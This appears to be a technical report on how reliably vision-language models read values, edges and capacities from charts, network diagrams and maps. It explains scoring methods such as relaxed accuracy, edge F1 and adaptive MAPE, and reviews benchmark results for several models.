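# How reliably multimodal models read quantities from charts, graphs and maps, and how reading errors affect their answers

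## What a model must read from a figure, and how the reading is scored

A vision-language model (VLM), which many papers call a multimodal large language model, takes images and text as input and produces text. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's recent GPT models and the open-weight Qwen3-VL. People give these models charts, network diagrams and maps, and ask questions whose answers depend on quantities in the picture, such as the combined sales of two products, the amount of water a network of pipes can carry, or the distance between two towns.

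In this report, structured quantities are definite values or relations in a figure that someone can check, such as the height of a bar or the presence of an arrow between two boxes. A VLM can get a question about them wrong in two ways. In a perception error, the model misreads or misses a fact in the figure, or invents one. In a reasoning error, it has the facts right but makes a mistake in the calculation, inference or program it builds on them. A wrong final answer doesn't show which kind of error occurred, so researchers also score the reading separately. To do that, they need to know what there is to read in a figure and when a reading counts as correct.

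### From image to answer

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a connector converts those vectors into the form that a language model takes as input, and the language model writes the answer piece by piece. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole as a chain of functions. In simplified notation:

answer = LM( Conn(Enc(image)), Text(question) )

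Enc is the vision encoder, Conn is the connector, and Text turns the question into vectors. LM is the language model, which receives the image vectors and question vectors as one sequence. All the information it gets from the image comes through Conn(Enc(image)).

The encoder usually divides the image into a grid of non-overlapping square patches and computes a vector for each. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels in its example. A single patch may contain the top of a bar, a stretch of gridline and half a digit, and its vector must represent all three. Smaller patches preserve more detail but produce more vectors, which take more computation to process.

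Connectors differ in how much they compress. Li and colleagues compare three models whose encoders each produce 576 patch vectors per image. LLaVA's connector passes on all 576, Qwen2.5-VL's merges each 2 × 2 group of neighbours and passes on 144, and Idefics2's passes on 64. The newer Qwen3-VL also merges 2 × 2 groups. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), that model also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, to preserve both fine and coarse visual information. *Molmo2* (2026) describes another way to preserve visual information, which is to give the model a shrunken copy of the whole image together with overlapping crops at higher resolution.

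Some models use a different design. In LLaMA-3.2, the image vectors never enter the prompt, and the language model accesses them through separate "cross-attention" layers. "Native" models, which *From Pixels to Words* (2026) surveys, have no separate vision encoder and feed the patches almost directly into the language model.

The software around the model often shrinks large images before any of these parts processes them, which can remove detail. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude processes images in patches of 28 × 28 pixels, and each model has a limit on the number of patches and on the length of the longer side. An image of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels shrinks to 2,576 × 1,449 on Claude 4.7 and later models, and to 1,456 × 819 on the others. At the smaller size, an axis label 12 pixels tall shrinks to between 4 and 5 pixels, and two lines 5 pixels apart end up about 2 pixels apart.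 OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels and lets the user choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, the "high" level reduces a 2,048 × 2,048 image to 1,600 × 1,600, while the "original" level leaves it unchanged. Two tests of the same model on the same chart can therefore use images of different resolutions.

Later losses are harder to see from outside the model. The encoder may not register a thin line, the connector may blur two neighbouring marks together, or the language model may fail to use correct information in the vectors. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) take measurements inside the model to tell these three failures apart. Companies that develop these models warn of weaknesses in much of what reading a figure requires. OpenAI lists small text, telling solid, dashed and dotted lines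 apart, precise location and counting among its models' weak points. Anthropic describes Claude's coordinates and counts as approximate.

### What there is to read

A chart is drawn from a data table with a row for each category or date, a column for each series, and a number in each cell. To recover one cell from a bar chart, a reader has to match a bar to its label, its colour to the legend and its height to the axis. If the axis has its 0 at pixel row 400 and its 100 at pixel row 200, counting from the top of the image, a bar whose top is at row 326 has the value (400 − 326) / (400 − 200) × 100 = 37. An error of one pixel shifts the value by half a unit. If the designer has printed the number above the bar, the reader can read that text instead of measuring the bar's height.

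A graph, in the mathematical sense, consists of nodes and of edges that join them. A drawing usually shows the nodes as circles or boxes and the edges as lines or arrows. Its content fits into a list of nodes and an adjacency matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j records whether an edge runs from node i to node j. Xie and Tong (2026), in *VisAdj*, define the recovery of a graph from its picture in this way, with 1 for an edge and 0 for none. In a flow network each edge also has a capacity, the most that can flow along it, and the capacity takes the place of the 1. A small network with a source s, a destination t and two nodes between them might look like this:

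| From \ to | s | a | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 4 in the first row means that up to four units can flow from s to a. The 0 in row a, column s means that nothing can flow back. A line without an arrowhead would fill both entries. The matrix has room for only one number per pair of nodes, so it can't separately record two different connectors between the same boxes. *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a list of edges, in which the same pair may appear more than once with different types.

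Maps also contain a graph, in which places are nodes, roads or rail lines are edges, and lengths or travel times are the numbers on the edges. But position on the page also carries meaning. *FRIEDA* (Pyo, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) lists four elements that a map reader has to interpret: the text, the legend, the scale and the compass. It sorts the relations between places into topological ones (one region borders another or lies within it), metric ones (distance) and directional ones. To find a distance, the reader measures a length on the map and converts it using the scale. If a 60-pixel scale bar stands for 2 kilometres, a 210-pixel road is 7 kilometres long. Direction depends on the north arrow, which does not always point up.

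To score a model's reading of a figure, the tester needs the true table, graph or map data. The easiest way to ensure this is to start with the data and draw the figure from it. *MapReason-OSM* (Venkatanarayanan and Isaac, 2026) does this with street maps. The model doesn't see the street graph behind each map, and a program checks the model's route against that graph. For existing figures, people have to write the reference by hand or correct a draft, and their mistakes affect the score.

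### The task state

Few questions need the whole figure. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, use the term task state for the facts in a figure that suffice to answer a given question, in a form that a program can score exactly. Let W be the data behind the figure, q the question, z the task state and y the correct answer. Then

z = g(q, W) and y = φ(q, z)

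The function g extracts the facts required to answer the question, without changing them. The function φ then performs the required operation on those facts. In the paper's example, a chart contains two bars, A and B, and the question is what they add up to. The task state is the pair (37, 52), φ is addition, and the answer is 89. The pair and the question are enough to work out the answer without the chart. Redrawing the chart in other colours, or as a line chart, doesn't change the task state.

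This clearly separates perception errors from reasoning errors. If the bars show 37 and 52 and the question asks for their sum, a model that reads the first bar as 31 and answers 83 has made a perception error, while one that reads both bars correctly and answers 99 has made a reasoning error. A model that misreads the bars as 36 and 53 still gets the correct sum, 89, so scoring only the final answer misses both perception errors. Because the task state has a fixed form, a tester can also ask for it separately from the answer, and can give the model the correct state as text to see whether it solves the problem.

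The size of z depends on the question. "Is there an edge from a to b?" needs one entry of the matrix above, while "How much can flow from s to t?" usually needs every capacity in the network. The difficulty of φ also varies widely. Adding two numbers is trivial, but *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) points to counting problems on graphs, such as finding how many routes connect two nodes without visiting any node twice, for which no efficient general method is known even with the graph written out in full.

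### Scoring an answer

The simplest score is exact match, which is 1 if the model's answer equals the reference and 0 if not. Accuracy is the average of these scores over all questions. The scoring program first converts both answers to a standard form, so that "89" and "89.0" match. Wang and colleagues count an answer in an unusable format as wrong.

Exact match is too strict for a bar without a printed value, where even a careful person may read 36.5 for 37. *ChartQA* (2022), a widely used set of questions about charts, took over a softer rule from an earlier dataset called PlotQA. Its name is relaxed accuracy, and it accepts a numerical answer within 5% of the reference while still requiring an exact match for words. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) gives the formula, with y for the reference and ŷ for the model's answer:

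score = 1 if |y − ŷ| / max(|y|, 10⁻⁸) ≤ 0.05, and 0 otherwise

The tiny constant prevents a division by zero. It also means that when the true value is 0, practically nothing but 0 passes.

For a reference answer of 89, the 5% rule accepts anything from 84.55 to 93.45. A model could read the first bar as 33, which is 11% too low, add 52, answer 85 and pass. The margin is far too wide for years, since 5% of 2008 is about a century. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that 1995 would be accepted when the correct answer is 2008. It allows the 5% margin only for values that a reader has to estimate, and requires an exact match for anything printed on the chart. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps the margin for ordinary numbers, requires years to match exactly, and grades labels by text similarity. Scores under these different rules are not interchangeable, even where papers use the same name for them.

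Map questions allow wider margins of error. Pyo and colleagues accept a distance within 20% of the reference, and a compass direction at most one step from the reference among the eight main directions. If the answer is north, northwest and northeast also count. A random guess among the eight directions is therefore right three times in eight, which may explain part of the difference when a model seems better at directions than at distances.

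### Scoring a transcription

A transcription is the model's written version of the table, graph or map data. Scoring a graph by the share of matrix entries that are right overstates how well the model read it. For example, a network with 20 nodes has 380 possible directed edges. If 30 of them exist, a model that reports no edges gets 92% of the entries right.

Researchers therefore count edges. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TopoAgent*, use the standard definitions:

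precision = correct edges reported / all edges reported

recall = correct edges reported / all edges in the figure

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a model cannot score well by reporting only high-confidence edges or by reporting every plausible edge. If a drawing has 10 edges and the model reports 9, of which 8 are real, precision is 8/9, recall is 8/10, and F1 is about 0.84.

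Scores depend heavily on what counts as correct. In *TopoAgent*, an edge is correct only if both node names and the direction match, so a reversed arrow counts as two errors, an invented edge and a missing one. A line without an arrowhead counts as two directed edges. If the model misreads a node's name, every edge at that node is marked wrong, even if the model traced all the lines correctly. Xie and Tong avoid this problem by matching nodes by their position in the image.

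None of these versions scores the labels on edges. *Knossos and Ariadne* adds a stricter score, typed-edge F1, which counts an edge only if its type is also correct. Capacities can be scored the same way, and this stricter score is the relevant one for questions about flow. If 2 of the 8 correct edges above have the wrong capacity, only 6 still count, and F1 drops from 0.84 to 0.63.

The strictest score is exact transcription, which is 1 if every item matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Xie and Tong report a similar measure, the share of recovered graphs that are isomorphic to the true one, meaning they have the same pattern of connections. Isomorphism ignores names, so a graph with the labels of two nodes swapped still passes, even though it would lead to wrong answers about either node. Xie and Tong also report the graph edit distance, the smallest number of nodes and edges that must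 be added or deleted to turn the model's graph into the true one.

### Why good readings add up to few correct figures

High scores per item are compatible with very few exact transcriptions. Suppose a task state has m items, and the model gets each one wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The probability that the whole state is exact is

(1 − e)^m

If a model reads each item with 98% accuracy and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of transcribing all 50 items correctly. Nearly two in three transcriptions would contain at least one error.

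| Accuracy per item | 2 items | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 96% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The chance of reading everything a task needs correctly depends on the number of items in the task state, which may be far smaller than the number in the figure. A model that reads each item with 98% accuracy gets both bars of a two-bar sum right 96% of the time, however crowded the rest of the chart is. On a flow problem with 50 capacities, the same model will usually misread at least one and start from a wrong network. To transcribe 90% of such networks exactly, it would need about 99.8% accuracy on each capacity.

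The formula assumes that errors are independent, and real errors often are not. With 50 items per figure and an average error rate of 2%, the share of exact transcriptions could be anywhere from 0 to 98%. It is 0 if every figure contains exactly one error, and 98% if one figure in fifty has every item wrong and the rest are perfect. Charts can produce the second pattern, since a model that misreads the numbers on the axis will get every unlabelled bar wrong.

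## Reading values from charts

To read a value from a bar chart, a model has to find the right bar and then measure it against the axis. Mistakes in finding the bar can cause much larger errors than mistakes in measuring it. In a chart of company sales, for example, a model that confuses two shades of blue in the legend reports another company's sales, which can differ from the correct value by any amount. If it finds the right bar but places the top a little too high, the answer is off by a few units.

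### From position to value

The last step is linear interpolation. If the mark is at pixel row p, and two ticks with the values v₁ and v₂ are at rows p₁ and p₂, then

v = v₁ + (p₁ − p) / (p₁ − p₂) × (v₂ − v₁)

If a chart's vertical axis has 0 at pixel row 400 and 100 at pixel row 100, a bar whose top is at row 238 has the value (400 − 238) / 300 × 100 = 54. Each unit takes up 3 pixels, so an error of 9 pixels in locating the top gives a reading of 51 or 57. Both readings are wrong under the 5% rule, which accepts answers from 51.3 to 56.7. Claude processes images in patches, and 9 pixels is about a third of a patch's width.

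On this axis, a 9-pixel error always changes the reading by 3 units, which is a larger relative error for short bars. To stay within 5% of the true value, a reader can misplace the top of a bar with a value of 90 by 13 pixels, but the top of a bar with a value of 10 by only 1 pixel.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, and the reader has to interpolate between the logarithms:

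log v = log v₁ + (p₁ − p) / (p₁ − p₂) × (log v₂ − log v₁)

On a logarithmic axis where pixel row 400 is 1 and row 100 is 1,000, a mark at row 238 stands for about 42. A reader who treats the axis as linear gets about 540. A 9-pixel error multiplies or divides the value by 1.23 wherever the mark is, so for this mark the reader gets about 51 or 34.

A truncated axis starts above zero. If pixel row 400 marks 50 and row 100 marks 100, a bar that reaches row 238 has a value of 77, but a reader who assumes that bars start at zero would read it as 54. Bar lengths are also not proportional to values. On this axis, a bar of 77 is 1.8 times as long as a bar of 65, though its value is only 1.18 times as large.

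On a chart with two vertical axes, a model must also match each series to its axis. If the left axis runs from 0 to 100 and the right axis from 0 to 5, the same height means 54 for a series plotted on the left axis and 2.7 for one plotted on the right.

Some chart types need a different measurement. In a stacked bar, the value of an upper segment is the reading at its top minus the reading at its bottom, so an error in either reading affects it. The reader has to judge a pie slice by its angle and a point on a radar chart by its distance from the centre. In a bubble chart or a heat map, the reader compares the size or shade of a mark with a legend.

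Some tests score intermediate quantities as well as the final answer. *PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) does this for engineering plots such as stress–strain curves and pump curves. A program draws 450 plots of 15 types from known parameters, and each test item has reference values for both.

### Printed values and estimated values

When a chart has its values printed on it, VLMs still have to find the right mark, but they can then read the value as text, which they do much better than estimating it from the graphic.

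In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on 50 bar, line and pie charts, each drawn once with printed values and once without. They measured the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average distance between the model's value and the true value, as a percentage of the true value.

| Request | Values printed | Values not printed |
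|---|---|---|
| One value at a time | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| The whole table at once | 1.3% | 7.2% |

The average error was four to six times as large on charts without printed values as on charts with them. For a bar with a value of 54, a 7% error is almost 4 units. Asking for one value at a time didn't reduce the error, so the length of the answer wasn't the cause.

In a separate trial, the same model produced the right rows and columns for 194 of 200 charts from *ChartQA*, so the table's layout wasn't the problem either. Slightly wrong numbers under the right headings are much harder for a user to notice than a missing column. One practitioner whom He and colleagues interviewed had seen models fill several consecutive cells with the same value.

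Much of what *ChartQA* tests is text reading. For *EncQA* (Mukherjee and Ren, 2025), one member of the team checked 1,250 of *ChartQA*'s human-written test questions by hand. The text in the image was enough to answer 81% of them, with no need to judge a length or position. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores 85.7% on *ChartQA*, but a model could achieve most of that score without being able to use an axis.

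### Whole tables from unlabelled charts

Researchers were converting charts to tables before general-purpose VLMs could do it. DePlot, a system from 2023, translated the chart image into a table, and a language model then did the calculation. Such a table is useful only if its numbers are right. ExChart-Bench, a benchmark built by He and colleagues, tests the accuracy of tables extracted from charts without printed values.

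The dataset contains 3,600 bar, line, scatter, pie and radar charts with 33,757 values. Of these charts, 744 are real and 2,856 are synthetic, drawn by programs. The team erased the printed numbers from the real charts with image-editing software, then measured the true values with WebPlotDigitizer, a tool in which a person marks the axes and clicks on each data point. For the synthetic charts, they took the values from the plotting code or the accompanying data. They also imitated poor scans by slightly rotating some of these charts, adding noise or lowering the resolution. The model receives the image and a table with all its headings but no numbers, and has to fill in the numbers.

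The score is a variant of MAPE that the paper calls Adaptive MAPE. It divides each error by the largest absolute value in the chart, V_max, instead of by the true value:

Adaptive MAPE = (1/n) × Σ |v̂ᵢ − vᵢ| / V_max × 100%

Here vᵢ is a true value, v̂ᵢ is the model's reading of it, and n is the number of values. If the tallest bar is 100, reading 13 for a bar of 10 counts as a 3% error, compared with 30% under ordinary MAPE. This is a sensible way to measure how accurately a model reads positions on a chart, because on a linear axis that starts at zero, being off by a given number of pixels produces the same error everywhere. But it also makes the scores look better than ordinary MAPE would. An Adaptive MAPE of 6% on a chart that goes up to 100 means an average error of 6 units, or 11% for a bar of 54.

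If the model returns a table of the wrong shape, every value in it counts as 100% wrong. The scores below, where lower is better, therefore include some formatting failures.

| Model | All | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.4 | 13.9 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 11.6 | 28.0 |
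| GLM-4.5V | 5.9 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.0 | 13.7 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 14.6 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B after training | 4.9 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 3.2 |

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but I expect the unevenness to last longer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best general model on bar, line and scatter charts, but its error on radar charts was 28%. He et al. suggest that this is because training data contain few radar charts. Larger models were not always more accurate. InternVL3.5 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, had a lower overall error (11.8%) than GPT-4o.

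The mistakes followed patterns. On line charts with a sudden spike or drop, models often repeated the previous value or smoothed out the change. They overestimated small values near the centre of radar charts, and they were less accurate on pie slices larger than half the circle. They often misread the values that came after a bar of height zero. On axes with numbers above 100,000, they often got the number of digits wrong.

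Later values in the table also tended to be less accurate than earlier ones, although large tables were only slightly worse overall than small ones. The paper's explanation is that the model partly bases each new value on those it has already written, so errors accumulate. If so, errors within one chart are not independent.

### Training a small model to read axes

The last row of the table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after He and colleagues trained it in two stages. They based the stages on the theory that people learn to use a coordinate system before they read whole charts.

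In the first stage, the model had to give the coordinates of a single point shown on a pair of axes or a circular grid. The team generated 40,000 images for each coordinate system, with varied ranges, tick marks and styles. In the second stage, the model learned to write out complete tables from 50,000 synthetic charts. Both stages adjusted the last four layers of the vision encoder, the connector and a small set of weights added to the language model, which together make up about 1.7% of all parameters.

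The overall error fell from 16.0% to 4.9%, the lowest of any model in the comparison. Part of this gain came from returning fewer unusable tables rather than from reading values more accurately. Before training, the model returned an unusable table for about one chart in ten. If those charts were of average size, they account for about 10 of the original 16 percentage points of error. After training, fewer than 1% of its tables were unusable.

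The small trained model also had an advantage, because the same pipeline produced its training charts and the synthetic charts that make up four-fifths of the benchmark. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.5V read bar and line charts more accurately. The trained model scored highest overall because of its results on scatter, pie and radar charts.

The researchers also trained a version without the first stage, the single-point exercise, to see whether it was necessary. This version's overall error was 5.9%, about one percentage point higher than with the exercise. The exercise cut the error from 10.8% to 5.7% on bar charts and from 4.6% to 3.2% on radar charts, but the version without it was slightly better on line, scatter and pie charts. These results are fairly weak support for the idea that a model must learn coordinates first.

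He and colleagues don't consider an error of 4.9% good enough for unsupervised use, and they tested the model as an assistant to a person. Twelve participants from a university each processed 24 real charts. The participants marked known points on the axes, the program drew the model's values on top of the chart, and the participants dragged any misplaced points to the right position. An experimenter had to confirm that every point was accurate to the pixel before they could move on to the next chart.

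Charts with 6 values took 31 seconds on average, and charts with 15 took 33 seconds. The difference was small because most of the work was in marking the axes. Participants rated their satisfaction with the corrected data at 4.9 out of 5, and the accuracy of the model's own values at 3.7. The study had no group that did the same charts by hand, so it doesn't show how much time the model saved. The paper compares its times with published ones for ChartSense, an older semi-automatic tool that took about 34.5 seconds for bar charts with nine values, but those times came from different people and charts.

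### Position, length, area and colour

Mukherjee and Ren's *EncQA* tests how much chart reading depends on the visual encoding, meaning the property of a mark that represents the number. Comparing bar, line and pie charts would not isolate this effect, because they differ in many ways at once. *EncQA* has 2,250 questions about 2,076 simple synthetic charts. Some charts show values as the length of a bar, others as the position of a dot, the area of a circle or square, or the lightness of a colour. The questions for each encoding cover several tasks, such as reading one value, finding the largest or smallest mark, and computing an average.

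The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of these tasks. GPT-4o, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, and the open model InternVL2-26B are all from 2024. A value counts as correct if it is within 5%.

| Encoding | Value: GPT-4o | Value: o1 | Value: InternVL2-26B | Extreme: GPT-4o | Extreme: o1 | Extreme: InternVL2-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 | 34 | 72 | 99 | 97 | 100 |
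| Position | 54 | 48 | 48 | 93 | 97 | 83 |
| Area | 20 | 14 | 10 | 96 | 98 | 85 |
| Lightness | 16 | 16 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 72 |

GPT-4o always found the darkest or lightest circle, but it correctly gave the value of a shade only 16% of the time. It could evidently distinguish the marks but usually couldn't convert a shade into a number. All the models did better with lengths and positions, which they could read from an axis, than with areas and shades, for which they needed the legend.

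Even the scores for lengths and positions are less impressive than they look. The values in these charts come from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so answering "50" every time, without looking at the chart, would be within 5% of the true value about 38% of the time. GPT-4o got the same score for lengths and about half that score for areas.

The same property of the data may explain a result that surprised Mukherjee and Ren. For areas and shades, the models' errors were no larger for the average of all the marks than for the value of one mark, even though an average requires more readings. Averages of five such values lie closer to 50 than single values do, so a vague guess in the middle of the range produces a smaller error.

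Correlation was harder to judge than extremes. When asked whether two variables were correlated, GPT-4o answered correctly 96% of the time from a scatter plot but only 51% of the time from a bar chart, about what guessing between the two possible answers would give.

Mukherjee and Ren also tested whether letting a model reason before it answers helps. In the main test, GPT-4o could write only 30 tokens (short pieces of text), too few to reason first. With up to 500 tokens and an instruction to think step by step, it improved on tasks that combine counting or reading with another operation, such as listing all the colours with more than a given number of marks. Accuracy did not improve for most combinations of task and encoding. The reasoning model o1 was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o at reading single lengths and positions. Larger versions of InternVL2 were often no better than smaller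 ones.

These charts are deliberately plain, with default fonts and no overlapping marks, so the results provide little evidence of how well the models read cluttered charts. The models are also two years old, so their exact scores are not a reliable guide to how current models perform.

### Seeing a bar and knowing which one it is

*EncQA* compares encodings, while *ChartProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) divides chart reading into skills and tests each with separate questions. Perception questions require no names or axis values. They ask, for example, how many bars there are, which position the tallest one is in, or whether the bars rise from left to right. Grounding questions connect marks with names and values, for instance by asking which category a bar belongs to, what value a named bar has, or where in the image it is. Simple-reasoning questions require a single operation, such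 as a sum, a ranking, or a difference. A program computes all the correct answers from the data and code behind the chart.

In this report, wrong answers to both the perception and grounding questions count as perception errors. A model that reads 37 and 52 correctly but assigns them to the wrong companies has misread the chart. Wrong answers to the simple-reasoning questions are harder to classify, because the model may have misread the bars or added them incorrectly.

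Khoshnoodi and Bargal then trained three open models on one skill at a time, using 1,000 bar charts, and tested them on other charts. None of the training included complex questions, which combine several steps. The next table shows the results on bar charts before and after training on perception questions alone. The first three score columns show the percentage of correct answers. The last shows how closely the text of the model's answer to a complex question matches the reference answer, on a scale up to 100.

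| Model | Perception | Grounding | Simple reasoning | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 36.8 → 85.9 | 52.1 → 55.6 | 53.5 → 49.0 | 24.0 → 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2 → 57.4 | 25.6 → 39.5 | 12.6 → 50.2 | 8.6 → 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.3 → 71.6 | 26.6 → 31.4 | 6.5 → 5.8 | 17.3 → 22.2 |

All three models improved greatly at perception and at answering complex questions, which they had not been trained on. Grounding improved much less, so training on comparing bars apparently does little to help a model match names and values to bars. InternVL and LLaVA became slightly worse at simple reasoning, and InternVL's simple reasoning score dropped by 17.9 points when it was trained on grounding alone.

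The authors conclude that many failures on complex questions come from weak reading rather than weak reasoning. That may well be right, but the comparison with the untrained models exaggerates the effect. LLaVA's initial perception score of 0.3% is lower than guessing would produce, since some questions have only a few possible answers. Many of its answers were probably in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. Training with short answers to any kind of question would fix that.

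The results on CLEVR, a set of images of simple three-dimensional objects, support the same conclusion. InternVL's simple-reasoning score on these images rose from 13.6% to 80.1% after training on perception questions about bar charts, and to 85.5% after training on grounding questions. Neither kind of training on bar charts is likely to have taught the model to reason about cubes and spheres.

Comparing the trained versions with each other is fairer, because they all learned the same answer format. InternVL's scores on complex questions about bar charts were almost the same whichever skill it was trained on: 36.7 for perception, 36.5 for grounding and 36.6 for simple reasoning. Qwen scored 28.1 on these questions after training on perception and grounding together, but 23.2 after training on simple reasoning alone. On pie charts, which were not in the training data, its scores were 36.6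 and 28.8. The combined training used more examples, but Khoshnoodi and Bargal report similar trends when they kept the number equal. For one of the three models, Qwen, there is therefore reasonable evidence that reading was the main obstacle.

### How recent models score

Current models have little room left to improve on some established benchmarks. CharXiv consists of questions about real charts, and its reasoning questions require more than describing the chart. According to jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, an unofficial wiki page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 88.9% on the reasoning questions without tools and 93.5% with them. The page gives 80.5% and 89.9% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

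*ChartMuseum* (2025) focuses more on visual judgements that are hard to make from text. It has 1,162 expert-written questions about real charts from 184 sources. The paper also reports a test using synthetic charts, with questions that readers can answer only by eye. As the charts became more complex, the models of the time became much less accurate, while people remained accurate.

The hardest of the recent tests is Chartography, which Surge AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, published in 2026. Professionals who work with specialised charts wrote its 100 tasks. The charts include candlestick charts of share prices, contour maps and wind roses, which show how often the wind blows from each direction. Many questions require the reader to estimate unlabelled values or follow one line among several that overlap. Experts set the acceptable range of answers separately for each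 chart type, because people can read some types more precisely than others. The best model scored 45% at the time of publication.

Anthropic tested its own models on Chartography for the Claude Fable 5.1 system card (September 2026). It ran each model both without tools and with a cropping function and a computing environment that contained the image file and standard software libraries. The system card reports no scores for CharXiv or ChartMuseum.

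| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |

With tools, a model can enlarge part of the chart, use a program to find the pixel rows of the ticks and the mark, and interpolate the value instead of estimating it by eye. Fable 5.1 knows as much about candlestick charts and wind roses without tools as with them, so ignorance of chart conventions can't explain most of the tasks it fails without them. Imprecise measurement is the more likely cause. The tools also shrink the gap between the best and worst models from 13 points to about 3. Anthropic adds that letting a model crop and analyse the image with code can be much cheaper than having it think for longer.

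## Reading nodes, edges and capacities from drawn graphs

VLMs find the nodes of a drawn graph fairly reliably and make most of their mistakes on the edges between them. A model that follows an edge to the wrong node ends up with a different network, whereas one that misjudges the height of a bar by a few pixels usually reports a value that is only a little off. Capacities are printed as numbers, but the model still has to match each number to its edge.

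### From drawing to matrix

Suppose a drawing of the small flow network from earlier has s on the left, a at the top, b at the bottom and t on the right. Five arrows join them: s→a with capacity 4, s→b with 3, a→b with 1, a→t with 2, and b→t with 5. To fill in the adjacency matrix, a reader has to do four things:

1. Find the nodes and read their names. A model that misses b also loses the three edges that start or end there.
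2. Follow each line to both ends. A faint line may go unnoticed, which leaves a 0 where there should be a number. Where lines cross or pass close to a node, the model may invent an edge, or start at the right node and finish at the wrong one.
3. Read the direction. The only clue is usually an arrowhead a few pixels wide. If the model reverses the arrow, the number moves to the mirror-image cell of the matrix. If it overlooks the arrowhead and takes the line as two-way, it fills both cells.
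4. Attach the capacity. The number usually sits near the middle of its line, where other lines may run close by. A model can read the digit correctly and give it to the neighbouring edge.

A VLM may write out the matrix without going through these steps one at a time, but it must get all of them right for the matrix to be correct. The table shows how a single error affects the example. The last column counts an edge as correct only if its capacity is also right.

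| Error | What the model reads | Change in the matrix | Edge F1 | F1 with capacities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed node | No node b | Row b and column b disappear | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Missed edge | No arrow from a to b | (a, b): 1 → 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Invented edge | Extra arrow from s to t, capacity 2 | (s, t): 0 → 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Wrong endpoint | The arrow from s to b ends at t | (s, b): 3 → 0, (s, t): 0 → 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
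| Reversed arrow | b→a instead of a→b | (a, b): 1 → 0, (b, a): 0 → 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Swapped capacities | a→b has 2, a→t has 1 | (a, b): 1 → 2, (a, t): 2 → 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Only the stricter score in the last column detects the swapped capacities.

### Nodes and edges compared

Early studies found a gap between how well models read nodes and how well they read edges, and *When Vision Meets Graphs* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. The VisionGraph benchmark (2024) tested node and edge recognition separately from graph problems such as finding the shortest path. Models without special training often missed nodes or attached edges to the wrong nodes. GITA (2024) built a larger dataset and found that models coped better with new drawings after training on varied layouts, node shapes and line widths. In VGCure (2025), accuracy fell sharply on questions that depended on exactly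 which nodes a relation joined. A 2025 study of system maps, which policy researchers use to show how factors influence each other, found that models listed nodes fairly reliably but did worse on edges, especially on their direction and on whether one factor raises or lowers another.

Guo and colleagues measured the gap on diagrams that people had made for other purposes. Their benchmark, TopoBench-180, has 54 web-style diagrams, such as food webs, which use arrows to show relations, and 126 network-style diagrams, in which most lines have no direction. The web-style diagrams average 10 nodes and 14 edges. The models in the table are from 2024 and 2025, and the scores are F1 percentages.

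| Model | Web-style: nodes | Web-style: edges | Network-style: nodes | Network-style: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 32.8 | 85.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 95.5 | 43.8 | 76.0 | 47.5 |
| InternVL3 8B | 84.5 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 83.8 | 37.8 | 63.9 | 29.6 |

Misread nodes explain only a small part of the edge errors. If GPT-4o reads 93% of the nodes correctly and its mistakes are random, it gets both ends of an edge right about 86% of the time (0.93²). Its edge F1 is only 32.8, so most of the edge errors must come from misreading lines and arrowheads.

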